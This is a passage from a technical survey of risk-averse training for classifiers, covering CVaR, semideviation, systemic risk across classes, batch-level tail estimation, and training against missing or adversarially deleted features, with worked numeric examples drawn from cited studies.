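The advantage of the separate measures over Gotoh and Uryasev's approach varied by dataset. Vitt and colleagues represented that approach by a mixture of the average and a single CVaR, which scored 0.935 on the tumour data, 0.654 on the diabetes data and 0.342 on the seismic data. The separate measures improved on the seismic score by only 0.002.

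Vitt and colleagues also report the CVaR of the test errors at tail fractions α of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, but these figures give no information beyond the average error. Correctly classified examples count as zero error, so tails this wide contain all the errors, and each CVaR is the average divided by α. For the more common class in the tumour data, for example, the ordinary support vector machine's average error is 0.000189 and its CVaR at α = 0.75 is 0.000252. On the seismic data, the ordinary machine had the lowest average error summed over the two classes, despite its low F1.

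### More than two classes

To sort images into ten digits with two-class machines, one can train ten that each separate one digit from the rest, or 45 that each separate a pair. The Crammer–Singer method, which Dentcheva and Tian use as their risk-neutral baseline, trains ten linear scores in one problem. Each training example has a slack, the smallest number z ≥ 0 that satisfies

z ≥ 1 + (score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

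for every wrong class j. Suppose an image of a 3 scores 2.0 as a 3, 1.6 as an 8 and 0.3 as a 5, with lower scores for the other digits. The 8 requires a slack of at least 0.6, and the 5 requires nothing because its value is −0.7. The slack is therefore 0.6, which is the hinge loss at the multi-class margin of 0.4.

The baseline sums the average slack of each class and adds a penalty on the squared weights of all the scores. Because it averages slack within each class, a class with 50 examples counts as much as one with 5,000.

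In the simplest risk-averse version, a coherent risk measure replaces each class average, and the objective is a weighted sum of the class risks plus the same penalty. Order-one semideviation adds one variable per example, which must be nonnegative and at least the example's slack minus the average slack of its class. The constraints remain linear, so a standard quadratic programming solver can handle the problem. Changing the baseline's penalty cannot in general reproduce the result, because the loss under semideviation has two kinks.

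Dentcheva and Tian use kernels, functions that measure how similar two inputs are, to extend this version to curved boundaries. The score of a new image is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. In the ordinary method, each training image's total influence has a fixed cap. With semideviation at κ = 1, the cap can nearly double for images with above-average slack and falls for images with below-average slack.

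Semideviation compares each slack only with the average of its own class. A slack of 0.6 gets extra weight in a class that averages 0.1 but not in a class that averages 0.9, so the weighted sum gives no extra emphasis to a class that is hard as a whole. A designer could raise that class's weight by hand, but with ten classes there are nine weights to choose.

### A risk measure across the classes

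The systemic version of the model applies a second risk measure to the class risks themselves. The name comes from finance, where the risk of a whole system is not simply the sum of its members' risks. If class i has risk Rᵢ and probability pᵢ, and the outer measure is order-one semideviation, the systemic risk is

R̄ + κ · [p₁(R₁ − R̄)+ + … + p_N(R_N − R̄)+]

where R̄ is the average class risk, p₁R₁ + … + p_N R_N. With three equally likely classes whose risks are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.4. Only the last class exceeds it, by 0.4, so the average excess is 0.133. At κ = 1 the systemic risk is 0.4 + 0.133 = 0.533. Three classes with a risk of 0.4 each would have a systemic risk of just 0.4.

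The hard class has a worst-case weight of 1.67 and the two easy classes have 0.67 each. Cutting the hard class's risk by 0.1 therefore lowers the systemic risk as long as each easy class's risk rises by less than 0.125, even if the average class risk goes up. This weighting promotes fairness between classes. Dentcheva and Tian promote fairness between groups of people by splitting each class by group, for example into men and women, and penalising differences between the resulting risks.

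The penalty applies to risks computed from slacks, so classes with equal risks can still have different error rates. It can also make the classifier worse on other classes by putting weight on a class that no classifier could separate well, such as a digit that is unrecognisable without its missing pixels.

When features are missing, the weights from the two layers multiply. Suppose 5% of the rows in one of three equally common classes are incomplete, which is 1.7% of all rows. Order-one semideviation within the class gives these rows a weight of up to 1.95, and the outer measure can multiply this by 1.67, for a combined weight of up to 3.25. The guarantee then covers an increase in incomplete rows from 1.7% to 5.4% of all rows. A single order-one semideviation over the pooled losses would cover an increase to 3.3%.

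### Solving the problem in two stages

Dentcheva and Tian write the systemic model as a two-stage stochastic program, in which one makes a decision and then responds to whichever of several scenarios occurs. The first-stage decision is the set of weights for all the scores, and each class is a scenario. The second stage computes the smallest slacks that the weights allow, and from them the class's risk. This needs no solver, because each slack is the largest of zero and the values that the wrong classes require.

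The class risks are convex functions of the weights, so a tangent to one of them never lies above it. The systemic risk is a maximum of weighted averages of the class risks, so any single one of these averages is also a lower bound. The algorithm collects such bounds, called cuts, and minimises the simplified function they define:

1. Choose starting weights.
2. For each class, compute the slacks, the risk and its slope with respect to the weights. Each slope gives a new tangent.
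3. Compute the systemic risk and the worst-case class weights, which give a cut for the outer measure.
4. If the systemic risk has fallen by at least a fixed share of the predicted improvement, make the current weights the new centre. Otherwise keep the old centre. In the first round, the starting weights are the centre.
5. Solve the master problem: find the weights that minimise the estimated systemic risk plus a multiple of the squared distance from the centre, subject to all the cuts.
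6. Stop if the estimate equals the systemic risk at the centre. Otherwise discard the cuts that had no influence on the solution and return to step 2 with the new weights.

With class risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the outer cut requires the estimate to be at least 0.222R₁ + 0.222R₂ + 0.556R₃. If the next weights give risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, this cut gives a lower bound of 0.378 on the systemic risk. The true value is 0.422, because the first and third classes are now both above the average. A cut with the new class weights is exact at this point. If the master problem had predicted 0.35, the fall from 0.533 to 0.422 would be 61% of the predicted improvement. The new weights would then become the centre if the required share were 30%.

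The distance term prevents large jumps while the cuts are still a poor approximation. Dentcheva and Tian prove that the centres converge to an optimal solution, even though the weights have no fixed limits.

The computational comparison with a standard solver uses problem size, not running time. With N classes, n features and M training examples, the full problem has N(n + 2) + M variables and N(M + 1) constraints. The master problem has 1 + N(n + 2) variables and at most 1 + N(n + 3) constraints, however many examples there are. For ten digits and 784 pixels, the sizes are as follows:

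| Training images per class | Whole problem: variables | Whole problem: constraints | Master: variables | Master: constraints, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 8,610 | 7,510 | 7,861 | 7,871 |
| 1,000 | 17,860 | 100,010 | 7,861 | 7,871 |

The master problem has less than a tenth of the full problem's constraints when there are 1,000 images per class. It is not usefully smaller with 75 images per class, and the algorithm has to solve it once per round. The work in step 2 grows in proportion to the number of images.

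The distance term also differs from the baseline's penalty because it penalises distance from the centre rather than the size of the weights, and it vanishes as the algorithm converges. The convergence proof covers the systemic risk alone, with no weight penalty. This matters for missing features because, with 784 pixels and few images, some set of scores is likely to give every training image a margin of at least 1. Every set that does so is then optimal, even one that relies on a handful of pixels.

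## Neural networks trained on tail risk and tested under shifts in the data

Dentcheva and Tian's algorithm computes the slack of every training image in each round. That would be too slow for most neural networks, which need many thousands of steps. Engineers therefore compute each step from a batch, a small random sample of the training examples. This works well for ERM, because the average gradient over a random batch equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset. Tail-risk training is harder to do in batches, because whether an example belongs to the tail depends on the losses of all the others.

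### The tail of a small batch

At α = 0.1, the tail of a batch of ten is just its largest loss. Suppose a tenth of the training examples are hard, with a loss of 3.0, and the rest have a loss of 0.1. The CVaR of the whole dataset is then 3.0. A random batch of ten contains no hard example with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and its CVaR is then only 0.1. The other 65% of batches have a CVaR of 3.0. The average over all batches is 1.99, which is a third too low. Larger batches reduce this bias, but slowly:

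| Batch size | Average CVaR of a batch, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.89 |
| Whole dataset | 3.00 |

The bias can only be downward. With the dataset's best threshold η, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the right CVaR on average over batches. But a batch's own CVaR uses the threshold that minimises the formula on that batch, so it is never higher than the value the formula gives with η.

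Training on the largest loss in each batch of ten therefore minimises a milder risk measure than the chosen α suggests. If a share v of the losses in a large dataset are larger than an example's loss, that example has an average weight of 10(1 − v)⁹. This is 10 for the largest loss, 3.9 at the edge of the worst tenth and 0.02 at the median. CVaR at α = 0.1 gives a weight of 10 to the whole worst tenth and 0 to everything else. With batches of ten, about 35% of the weight goes to examples outside the worst tenth.

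Carrying the threshold over from one batch to the next removes this bias. In the example, any threshold between 0.1 and 3.0 separates the hard examples from the easy ones. Training then ignores the easy examples and multiplies the gradients of the hard ones by 1/α, which is 10. The average step is correct, but individual steps vary a lot. Of batches of ten, 35% contain no hard examples and leave the network's weights unchanged. Another 39% contain exactly one, which gives a step of the right size, and 26% contain two or more, which makes the step at least twice as large as it should be.

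Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, think this noise is a likely reason CVaR training fails on neural networks. The stored-threshold method usually overflowed numerically at the learning rates that worked for ERM, so they had to use much smaller steps. In one comparison, ERM reached 85% training accuracy in nine passes through the data, while the stored-threshold method never got above 70%.

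### Sampling hard examples more often

Their remedy is to draw hard examples more often instead of multiplying their gradients. It works as follows:

1. Give every training example the same sampling weight.
2. Draw an example, or a batch, with probabilities that depend on the sampling weights.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on it.
4. Compute its new loss and divide this by the probability of drawing the example. Multiply its sampling weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the result.
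5. Recompute the probabilities and return to step 2.

The division in step 4 compensates for the fact that the algorithm rarely sees the losses of examples with low probabilities.

CVaR allows no example a weight above 1/α, so no probability may exceed 1/(αn). Without this limit, a single example could dominate the training. To enforce it, the algorithm computes wx/(1 + wx) for each example, where w is the example's sampling weight. It chooses x so that these numbers add up to αn, then divides them by αn to get the probabilities. With ten examples and α = 0.2, equal sampling weights give each example a probability of 10%. If one sampling weight rises to 16 and the others stay at 1, that example's probability is about 36% and the others have about 7% each. However large its sampling weight becomes, its probability stays below 50%, which is five times an equal share.

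The gradients are no larger than in ERM, so the same learning rates work. This method reached 85% training accuracy in seven passes. Sampling weights never fall, because losses are never negative. An example that the network has already learned therefore stays likely to be sampled until the weights of other examples catch up, so the sampling reflects past losses as well as current ones.

For losses between 0 and 1, Curi and colleagues prove that after T draws from n training examples, the training CVaR is within about √(n log n/T) of the lowest possible value, up to a constant factor. If that constant is 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 on 50,000 images takes about 54 million draws, or more than a thousand passes. The proof also assumes that training can nearly solve each reweighted ERM problem, which is NP-hard in general when the losses are not convex. The evidence that the method works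 for networks is therefore experimental.

The first experiments involved no shift. These are the results on the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Method | Accuracy | Average cross-entropy | CVaR of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94% | 0.24 | 2.49 |
| Adaptive sampling | 94% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| CVaR with a stored threshold | 59% | 1.32 | 2.02 |

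Adaptive sampling matched ERM's accuracy and had a slightly lower CVaR. But its CVaR would still be higher than that of a network that had learned nothing and gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. Such a network would have a cross-entropy of 2.30 on every image, and so a CVaR of 2.30 at every α.

Noisy steps are not the only cause of the stored-threshold method's low accuracy. Curi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on eight public two-class datasets, where the problem is convex and easier to solve. The stored-threshold method had the lowest CVaR on seven of them but was less accurate than ERM on all eight. On six, its average cross-entropy was between 0.66 and 0.70, close to the 0.69 of a classifier that gives every example a score of zero. Adaptive sampling was about as accurate as ERM, but its CVaR was higher than the stored-threshold method's on those seven datasets.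 Adaptive sampling seems to have been useful partly because it did not fully minimize the CVaR. Curi and colleagues also chose each classifier's settings by validation accuracy, which favors settings that don't sacrifice accuracy for a lower CVaR.

### Tracking the average loss

Mean–upper-semideviation depends less on the composition of a batch than CVaR does. In the dataset where a tenth of the losses are 3.0 and the rest are 0.1, the average loss is 0.39 and the order-one risk at κ = 1 is 0.651. Computed separately on batches of ten, the risk averages 0.625, which is 4% too low, compared with 34% for CVaR. With batches of one example, however, each loss equals its batch average, so the penalty is zero and the method becomes ERM.

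Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues solve this by keeping a running estimate of the average loss. Each step of their method uses one or two training examples:

1. Draw an example and compute its loss and gradient.
2. If the loss is below the running average, leave the gradient unchanged. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + κ, then draw a second example and subtract κ times that example's gradient.
3. Blend the result into a running average of earlier gradients, and move the network's weights in the opposite direction.
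4. Move the running average loss towards the latest loss, and adjust it for the effect that the change in the network's weights should have had.

Step 2 needs the subtraction because the penalty measures how far losses exceed the average, and these excesses shrink when the average rises. Classifier A has losses of 3.0, 1.0 and eight of 0.1. At κ = 1, before the subtraction, its two large losses get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. The subtraction happens only on the 20% of draws with above-average losses, but the second example can be any of the ten, so every weight falls by 0.2 on average. The final weights are 1.8 and 0.8, which are the worst-case weights for order-one semideviation. The running average doesn't have to be precise. For A, any estimate above 0.1 and up to 1.0 gives the same weights.

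Earlier methods for nested problems used two schedules of step sizes, updating the inner average quickly and the network slowly. This method needs only one schedule, which makes it a single time-scale method. It provably converges to stationary points, where no small change in the weights gives a first-order improvement, even for networks whose losses are neither convex nor smooth. A stationary point may not be the best solution, however.

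In a later version, Zhu and colleagues drop the running average of gradients and use three examples per step. They also prove a convergence rate under which halving the allowed error, measured by the squared slope of a smoothed objective, takes at most about eight times as many examples.

### Classes that become more or less common

Curi and colleagues tested adaptive sampling under shifts in how common the classes were, leaving the features intact. In the first test, they removed training examples from the more common class of each two-class dataset until it made up 10% of the training data. They left the test data unchanged and trained linear classifiers with α = 0.1. If the two classes are equally common in the test data, the reduced class needs a weight of 5, which is below the limit of 10, so the guarantee covers the shift.

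They also tried upsampling, which repeats examples of the rarer class until both classes are equally common. Averaged over the eight datasets, the test accuracies were:

| Training data | ERM | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 51% | 62% |
| Balanced by upsampling | 57% | 68% |

Adaptive sampling clearly helped, even when combined with upsampling. However, ERM's accuracy varied suspiciously between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.3, even though logistic regression is a convex problem. In another test, one class was ten times as common as the other in the training data and a hundred times as common in the test data. A classifier that always predicted the common class would be right about 99% of the time, but ERM averaged only 66% and adaptive sampling 89%. Some of adaptive sampling's advantage may therefore come from poorly trained baselines.

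Curi and colleagues tested neural networks on CIFAR-10. They removed training images so that the class sizes followed a power law, and kept the test set balanced. With an exponent of −1, for example, the tenth class has a tenth as many images as the first and makes up 3.4% of the training data, so its images need a weight of 2.9 to match the class's 10% share of the test set. The training method used no information about how unbalanced the data was and kept α at 0.1 throughout.

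Adaptive sampling had the highest accuracy at every degree of imbalance. Its lead over ERM was clear for VGG-16, an older image network, but small for ResNet-18, a newer one. Curi and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 may fit the training images almost perfectly, in which case the two methods' objectives nearly coincide. They did not test upsampling, a simpler remedy, on these networks, so it is unclear how much of VGG-16's gain it would also have achieved.

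Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues changed the training data more drastically by deleting every image of one class. They removed the zeros from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one of the ten classes from CIFAR-10. The remaining images kept all their pixels, and the test data still contained all ten classes. They trained a small network on each dataset, then repeatedly drew 100 test images and computed the loss. Semideviation training gave clearly lower test losses than ordinary training. When they left the training data intact, it did about as well as ordinary training or slightly worse.

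The ambiguity set can't explain this advantage, because none of its distributions include images of the deleted class. Lower losses also don't necessarily mean fewer errors. A network trained without zeros will probably misclassify nearly all of them, and its loss on them depends on the probability it gives the correct class. If that probability is 0.001, the cross-entropy is 6.9. If it is 0.00001, the cross-entropy is 11.5. Zeros make up a tenth of the test images, so that difference changes the average loss by 0.46 without changing any predictions. The comparison reports losses but not accuracy, so the gain could come largely from the network being less confident when it is wrong.

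Their third test used Adult, a table of census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They deleted 80% of the low-income rows from the training data but none of the columns, which reduced the low-income share from about three-quarters to about 39%. At κ = 1, order-one semideviation can weight this group by at most 1.61, which raises its share to 63%. The test data is about 76% low-income, so it is outside the ambiguity set. Semideviation training had lower test losses than a competing robust method, but they did not compare it with ERM.

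### Altered images and altered losses

In an experiment closer to the case of damaged inputs, Zhu and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on clean MNIST digits and tested it under two kinds of attack. They compared semideviation training with ordinary training and with a method by Aman Sinha and colleagues. Sinha's method changes each training image in 15 small steps that raise the loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. All three methods used about the same number of gradient computations.

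The first attack does degrade the inputs, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to make small changes that raise the loss as much as possible. With a suitable κ, semideviation training gave lower losses than ordinary training but higher losses than training on altered images. This is some evidence that tail-risk training on clean data can help when inputs get worse, although the results again include only losses, not error rates.

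However, these attacks are very different from missing pixels. They can change every pixel slightly, with changes tailored to each network, whereas blanking removes some pixels completely and usually doesn't depend on the network. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, blanking one white pixel moves an image a distance of 1, while Zhu and colleagues compared loss distributions at an attack strength of 0.6. A network that withstands small changes everywhere may still depend on a few pixels that later go missing.

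The second kind, which they call a semi-deviation attack, doesn't change the images at all. It replaces each test loss ℓ with

average loss + κ · (ℓ − average loss)+

At κ = 1, the attack raises every below-average loss to the average and leaves the others alone. For classifier A, the eight losses of 0.1 become 0.48, while 1.0 and 3.0 stay the same. The new average, 0.784, is A's order-one semideviation risk. The average loss under the attack is therefore the training objective computed on the test set. Semideviation training did better here than both alternatives, as expected, but this shows only that the low risk carried over from training images to ordinary test images.

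In a separate regression test, Zhu and colleagues trained on blog posts from 2010 and 2011, then predicted the number of comments on posts from 2012. The data shift naturally over time and no inputs are missing, but they used the test to compare penalties on the weights, not risk measures.

### Confident errors on medical images

Londschien's 2026 study of taxi fares also included neural networks and a natural shift over time, again with complete inputs. *Fragility-aware Classification for Understanding Risk and Improving Generalization* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead studies classifiers that are wrong but very confident. Its measure, the Fragility Index, compares pairs of one positive and one negative example. The ranking error is the negative example's predicted probability of being positive minus the positive example's, so it is above zero when the classifier ranks the pair the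 wrong way round.

The index is the smallest number k for which the average ranking error stays within a target plus k times the size of any shift in the data. If Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, gives the size of the shift and the target is zero, k is the value at which

k · log E[e^(ranking error/k)] = 0

This is the entropic risk from exponential tilting with t = 1/k. A low index means the classifier still meets the target when large errors get much more weight.

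Yang and colleagues give an example with two positive and two negative patients. Two classifiers both assign the positive patients probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The first gives the negative patients 0.2 and 0.7, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 75% and an AUC of 0.75, but the second is more confident in its one mistake. The second classifier's index is 0.163, compared with 0.073 for the first.

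Training replaces the ranking error with an ordinary loss, such as hinge loss. One version measures shifts with Kullback–Leibler divergence and emphasizes large losses in the same way as exponential tilting. The other measures shifts with Wasserstein distance and minimizes the differences between the classes' weights while keeping the average loss below a limit. It gives large losses no extra emphasis, so it is closer to ERM with a weight penalty than to tail-risk training.

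They tested linear versions on predicting heart disease in 918 patients. They trained on half the patients, with some labels flipped at random, and tested on the other half with correct labels. All the features remained intact. Both versions generally had better accuracy, AUC and index values than ERM. With 10% of the labels flipped, all three methods had similar accuracy and AUC but differed in confident errors, which the index was designed to measure. ERM made the most, followed by the Kullback–Leibler version and then the Wasserstein version, which puts no emphasis on large losses.

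For neural networks, Yang and colleagues used only the Wasserstein version, which they turned into a penalty on the last layer. They added this penalty to ERM with cross-entropy and trained ResNet-18 on nine collections of 28×28-pixel medical images. The images were intact, and they used the standard test sets without an added shift. In each cell below, ERM comes first and the penalised network second.

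| Dataset | Test images | Accuracy | AUC | Fragility Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 156 | 83.9%, 86.4% | 0.864, 0.878 | 0.253, 0.184 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 624 | 85.9%, 85.7% | 0.956, 0.934 | 0.134, 0.128 |
| PathMNIST | 7,180 | 83.2%, 84.0% | 0.968, 0.957 | 0.086, 0.086 |
| OrganSMNIST | 8,827 | 74.7%, 76.1% | 0.962, 0.951 | 0.224, 0.195 |
| TissueMNIST | 47,280 | 65.1%, 64.4% | 0.902, 0.901 | 0.153, 0.151 |

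Accuracy rose on seven of the nine datasets, and the average change across all nine was a gain of 0.75 percentage points. AUC fell on eight. The largest gain in accuracy, on BreastMNIST, amounts to about four more images classified correctly. The index improved on eight datasets and cross-entropy on six. This fits with the penalty's effect, because smaller differences between the classes' weights make the predicted probabilities less extreme, so mistakes are less confident even if the predictions stay the same. The penalised networks also needed 43% more passes through the data on average.

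This penalty applies only to the last layer, whose inputs the network has computed from the whole image, so the earlier layers can still rely on a small group of pixels. In this respect it differs from the penalties that make a linear classifier spread its weight over several features.

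## Training directly on deleted inputs

Tail-risk training on complete examples includes no images with missing pixels. An engineer who expects features to be missing when the classifier is used can instead delete some of them during training. The main decision is then which deletions to train on, which again means choosing between the average loss and the tail of largest losses, this time over deletions.

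### The most damaging deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) aim to protect classifiers against failing sensors by not giving any single feature too much weight. Penalizing large weights also spreads the weight across features, but they consider that too generic for this purpose. They assume that an adversary blanks up to K features in each training example, choosing the ones that matter most for classifying that example.

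In a linear classifier without a constant term, feature j contributes cⱼ = y·wⱼ·xⱼ to an example's margin, and the margin m is the sum of these contributions. Blanking a feature removes its contribution. Training minimises

λ‖w‖² + average over examples of { max over S of (1 − m + sum of cⱼ for j in S)+ }

where S can be any set of at most K features.

Suppose an example has four features and a margin of 2 under two classifiers. The features contribute 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 to the margin in a lopsided classifier, and 0.5 each in an even one. Both classifiers have a hinge loss of zero when all features are present. If the adversary deletes K = 2 features, it removes those contributing 1.4 and 0.2 in the lopsided classifier, which leaves a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.6. The even classifier keeps a margin of 1 and a loss of zero.

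Training can find the worst K features to delete without searching every combination, even though there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of 784 pixels. The worst set always consists of the features with the K largest positive contributions. These contributions sum to K times the CVaR of all the contributions at tail fraction K/d, where d is the number of features and negative contributions count as zero. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula therefore applies, and it turns the training problem into a quadratic program. Training against worst-case deletion is thus a kind of tail-risk training in which the tail consists of each example's most important features instead of the hardest examples.

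### The average deletion

The alternative is to delete features at random and minimise the average loss. The obvious way to do this is to train on many damaged copies of each example. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2014) did this with book reviews in *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines*, using between 1 and 256 copies, and the test error fell as the number of copies grew. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* gives formulas for the limit of infinitely many copies, so training needs only the original examples.

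In the usual version, each feature becomes zero with probability q, and the surviving features are divided by 1 − q so that the average score stays the same. For squared error, the expected loss on an example is then

(score − y)² + (q/(1 − q)) · [c₁² + c₂² + … + c_d²]

The first term is the loss on the complete example, and the second is the variance that the deletions add to the score. At q = 0.5, this variance is 2.08 for the lopsided classifier and 1.00 for the even one. For a given margin, the sum of squares is smallest when all features contribute equally, so this kind of training spreads the weight.

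Unlike an ordinary weight penalty, the penalty from deleting inputs depends on the values of the features as well as the weights. A pixel that is black in every image adds nothing to the penalty, whatever its weight, while a feature with large values adds a lot. Deletion also encourages the classifier to use weaker features, because they may be the only ones left.

The calculation is just as short for exponential loss, e^−m. Because the deletions are independent, the expected loss is a product with one factor per feature:

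[q + (1 − q)·e^(−c₁/(1−q))] × … × [q + (1 − q)·e^(−c_d/(1−q))]

At q = 0.5, this is 0.31 for the lopsided classifier and 0.22 for the even one. A 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ possible patterns of missing pixels but needs only 784 factors.

Cross-entropy has no exact formula of this kind, but a good approximation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

½ · p(1 − p) · (q/(1 − q)) · [c₁² + … + c_d²]

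Here p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Deletion training therefore adds the largest penalty to uncertain examples, where a missing feature could easily change the prediction. It adds only a small penalty to a mislabeled example that the classifier confidently assigns to another class, whereas CVaR would give that example the maximum weight.

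The hinge loss is harder because of its kink. Chen and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. If s is 1 minus the margin after deletion, the bound on the expected hinge loss is

½ · { E[s] + √E[s²] }

and both averages have simple formulas. At q = 0.5, with the surviving features scaled up, the bound is 0.38 for the lopsided classifier and 0.21 for the even one. The true expected losses are 0.21 and 0.06, so the bound is loose but ranks the two correctly. To minimise it, the algorithm solves a series of least-squares problems and adjusts the weight of each example after every round.

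Random deletion can also improve accuracy on complete inputs, because it limits overfitting. In *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, it reduced errors on Amazon product reviews by up to 22%. The best results came when q was 0.8 or 0.9, and the error rose sharply beyond 0.9. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error of a linear classifier with cross-entropy from 32.5% to 29.4%. Cross-validation often set the ordinary weight penalty to almost zero, which suggests that the deletions were already limiting overfitting enough.

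### Random deletion on handwritten digits

*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* also compares average-case and worst-case training on MNIST. All the classifiers were linear and trained on the 60,000 complete images. They were then tested on the 10,000 test images with each pixel blanked at a fixed probability, over a range of probabilities. Features went missing only at test time, unlike in Dentcheva and Tian's experiment.

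With half the pixels missing, training on random deletions improved performance by the following amounts, relative to training with the same loss and an ordinary weight penalty:

| Loss function | Improvement with 50% of pixels missing |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 40% |
| Exponential loss | 47% |
| Cross-entropy | 60% |

Average-case training with cross-entropy also beat Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method at every deletion level. With squared error or exponential loss, it beat that method only when many pixels were missing. The worst-case method was only modestly better than an ordinary support vector machine.

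This comparison changes the loss as well as the training method, because the worst-case method uses hinge loss. Chen, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with hinge loss for all three kinds of training in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015). Once more than 10% of the pixels were missing, average-case training made fewer errors than both the worst-case method and the ordinary support vector machine. Average-case training also did better with hinge loss than with cross-entropy, especially when more than half the pixels were missing. For classifiers with one hidden layer, training on deletions helped once more than 20% of the pixels were missing.

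These gains are large, and they come from a much simpler change than a new risk measure. But the researchers chose the settings, including q, separately for each deletion level, using a small validation set with the same share of missing pixels. An engineer may not know that share in advance, and would then need one setting for all levels.

### Deletions that are chosen or occur together

The test also favored average-case training because it deleted pixels independently, which is what that training assumes. Suppose a classifier has 100 features that each add 0.02 to the margin. If each feature disappears independently with probability 0.5, the margin falls from 2 to about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose instead that the features come from two sensors, 50 from each, and that the sensors fail independently with probability 0.5. The expected number of missing features is the same,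 but a quarter of the time both sensors fail and the margin is zero.

Average-case training can account for features that go missing together if its deletions follow the same pattern. For squared error, the formula then squares the sum of each group's contributions. If the features in the four-feature example fail in pairs, the first two together and the last two together, the added variance at q = 0.5 is 2.72 for the lopsided classifier and 2.00 for the even one, compared with 2.08 and 1.00 under independent deletions. The even classifier loses much of its advantage because spreading weight between two features that fail together gives no protection. This kind of failure can occur in medical data when a patient's insurance excludes a whole set of tests.

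Average-case training offers much less protection if someone chooses the deletions. When each feature is deleted independently with probability 0.1, the chance of losing 20 particular features is 10⁻²⁰, so that case has almost no effect on the average. But a spammer can leave out the 20 words that would identify a message as spam. Worst-case training covers this case if K is at least 20, because it takes the maximum loss over every set of up to K deleted features. For the same reason, it covers up to K sensors failing together.

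This protection becomes useless for large gaps. A typical MNIST digit has roughly 150 non-black pixels, so an adversary with K = 150 could erase it. Randomly deleting half the pixels removes only about 75 of those 150 and usually leaves a recognisable digit. A hand covering part of an image is between these cases because it removes many neighboring pixels but doesn't pick out the most informative ones. The MNIST results show that average-case training is better for scattered, random gaps, but they don't show which method is better for covered regions or deliberate deletions.

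### The worst few versions of each example

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a compromise called probabilistically robust learning. It asks a classifier to withstand most random changes to an input, but not every possible change. Ideally, training would minimise the value-at-risk of each example's loss over these changes. Since that is hard, Robey replaces it with CVaR:

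average over examples of { CVaR over random changes δ of ℓ(h; x + δ, y) }

Each example's tail consists of the changes that raise its loss the most, so each example needs its own threshold. Training with CVaR over examples instead uses a single threshold for the whole dataset. In each step, the algorithm draws several random changes for each image, adjusts the image's threshold, and updates the network using only the changes whose losses exceed it.

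The two kinds of CVaR can prefer opposite classifiers. Suppose one classifier gets every image wrong under 10% of the random changes. Another gets 10% of the images wrong under all changes and the rest right under all changes. With the 0/1 loss and α = 0.1, the results are:

| Criterion | Every image sometimes wrong | A tenth of images always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR over examples of each one's average error | 0.1 | 1.0 |
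| Average over examples of each one's CVaR | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Robey's criterion ranks the classifier that is reliable on nine images out of ten but does badly on the tenth above the one that spreads its errors across all images. CVaR over examples ranks them the other way. For deterministic classifiers under the 0/1 loss, CVaR over examples also reduces to the average error rate, while Robey's criterion does not.

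For data from two Gaussian classes, Robey proves how much easier it is for a classifier to withstand most random changes to an input than all of them. Each change moves the input to a random point in a ball around it. For any fixed α above zero, the extra error from requiring robustness, compared with the lowest possible ordinary error, shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of features d grows. If the classifier has to withstand every change, the extra error doesn't vanish. In high dimensions, a random change is nearly always almost perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so it hardly affects the score. Independent deletions of many small contributions average out in a similar way.

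### Replacing noise with deletions

Robey's experiments add random noise to every pixel. The same objective would work with random masks, which blank some features and leave the others unchanged. This is an adaptation, not an experiment that Robey reports, but the four-feature example shows what it would do. If each feature is missing with probability 0.5, there are 16 equally likely masks. Without scaling up the surviving features, the hinge losses are:

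| Masks averaged | Lopsided classifier | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 (α = 1) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Worst 8 (α = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Worst 4 (α = 0.25) | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Worst 1 (α = 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The worst mask blanks everything, so at the smallest α the objective has the same value for both classifiers. A larger α avoids this and still gives harmful masks more weight than averaging does.

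Unlike CVaR over complete examples, this objective could give a guarantee for features that are never missing in the original data. The guarantee covers any change in how often the masks occur, as long as no mask becomes more than 1/α times as common for any example. That condition is as strict as before when hundreds of pixels are masked independently, but the guarantee is much more useful if the masks represent a few realistic failures. For example, if training blanks one of ten sensors at random, α = 0.1 covers the permanent failure of any one of them.

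The guarantee may be too cautious, though, because the objective uses the worst sensor failure for each example separately. Suppose half the examples have a loss of 1 without sensor A, the other half have a loss of 1 without sensor B, and all other losses are zero. The objective is then 1, although the failure of either sensor alone would raise the average loss only to 0.5. If a sensor fails for every example at once, averaging over the examples first and then taking the CVaR over the masks would be more precise.

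Training on a small tail of the losses requires many masks per image. If training draws 20, the worst tenth contains two masks and the worst hundredth contains less than one. This is a practical difficulty because the network must process the image again for each extra mask.

### What the noise experiments found

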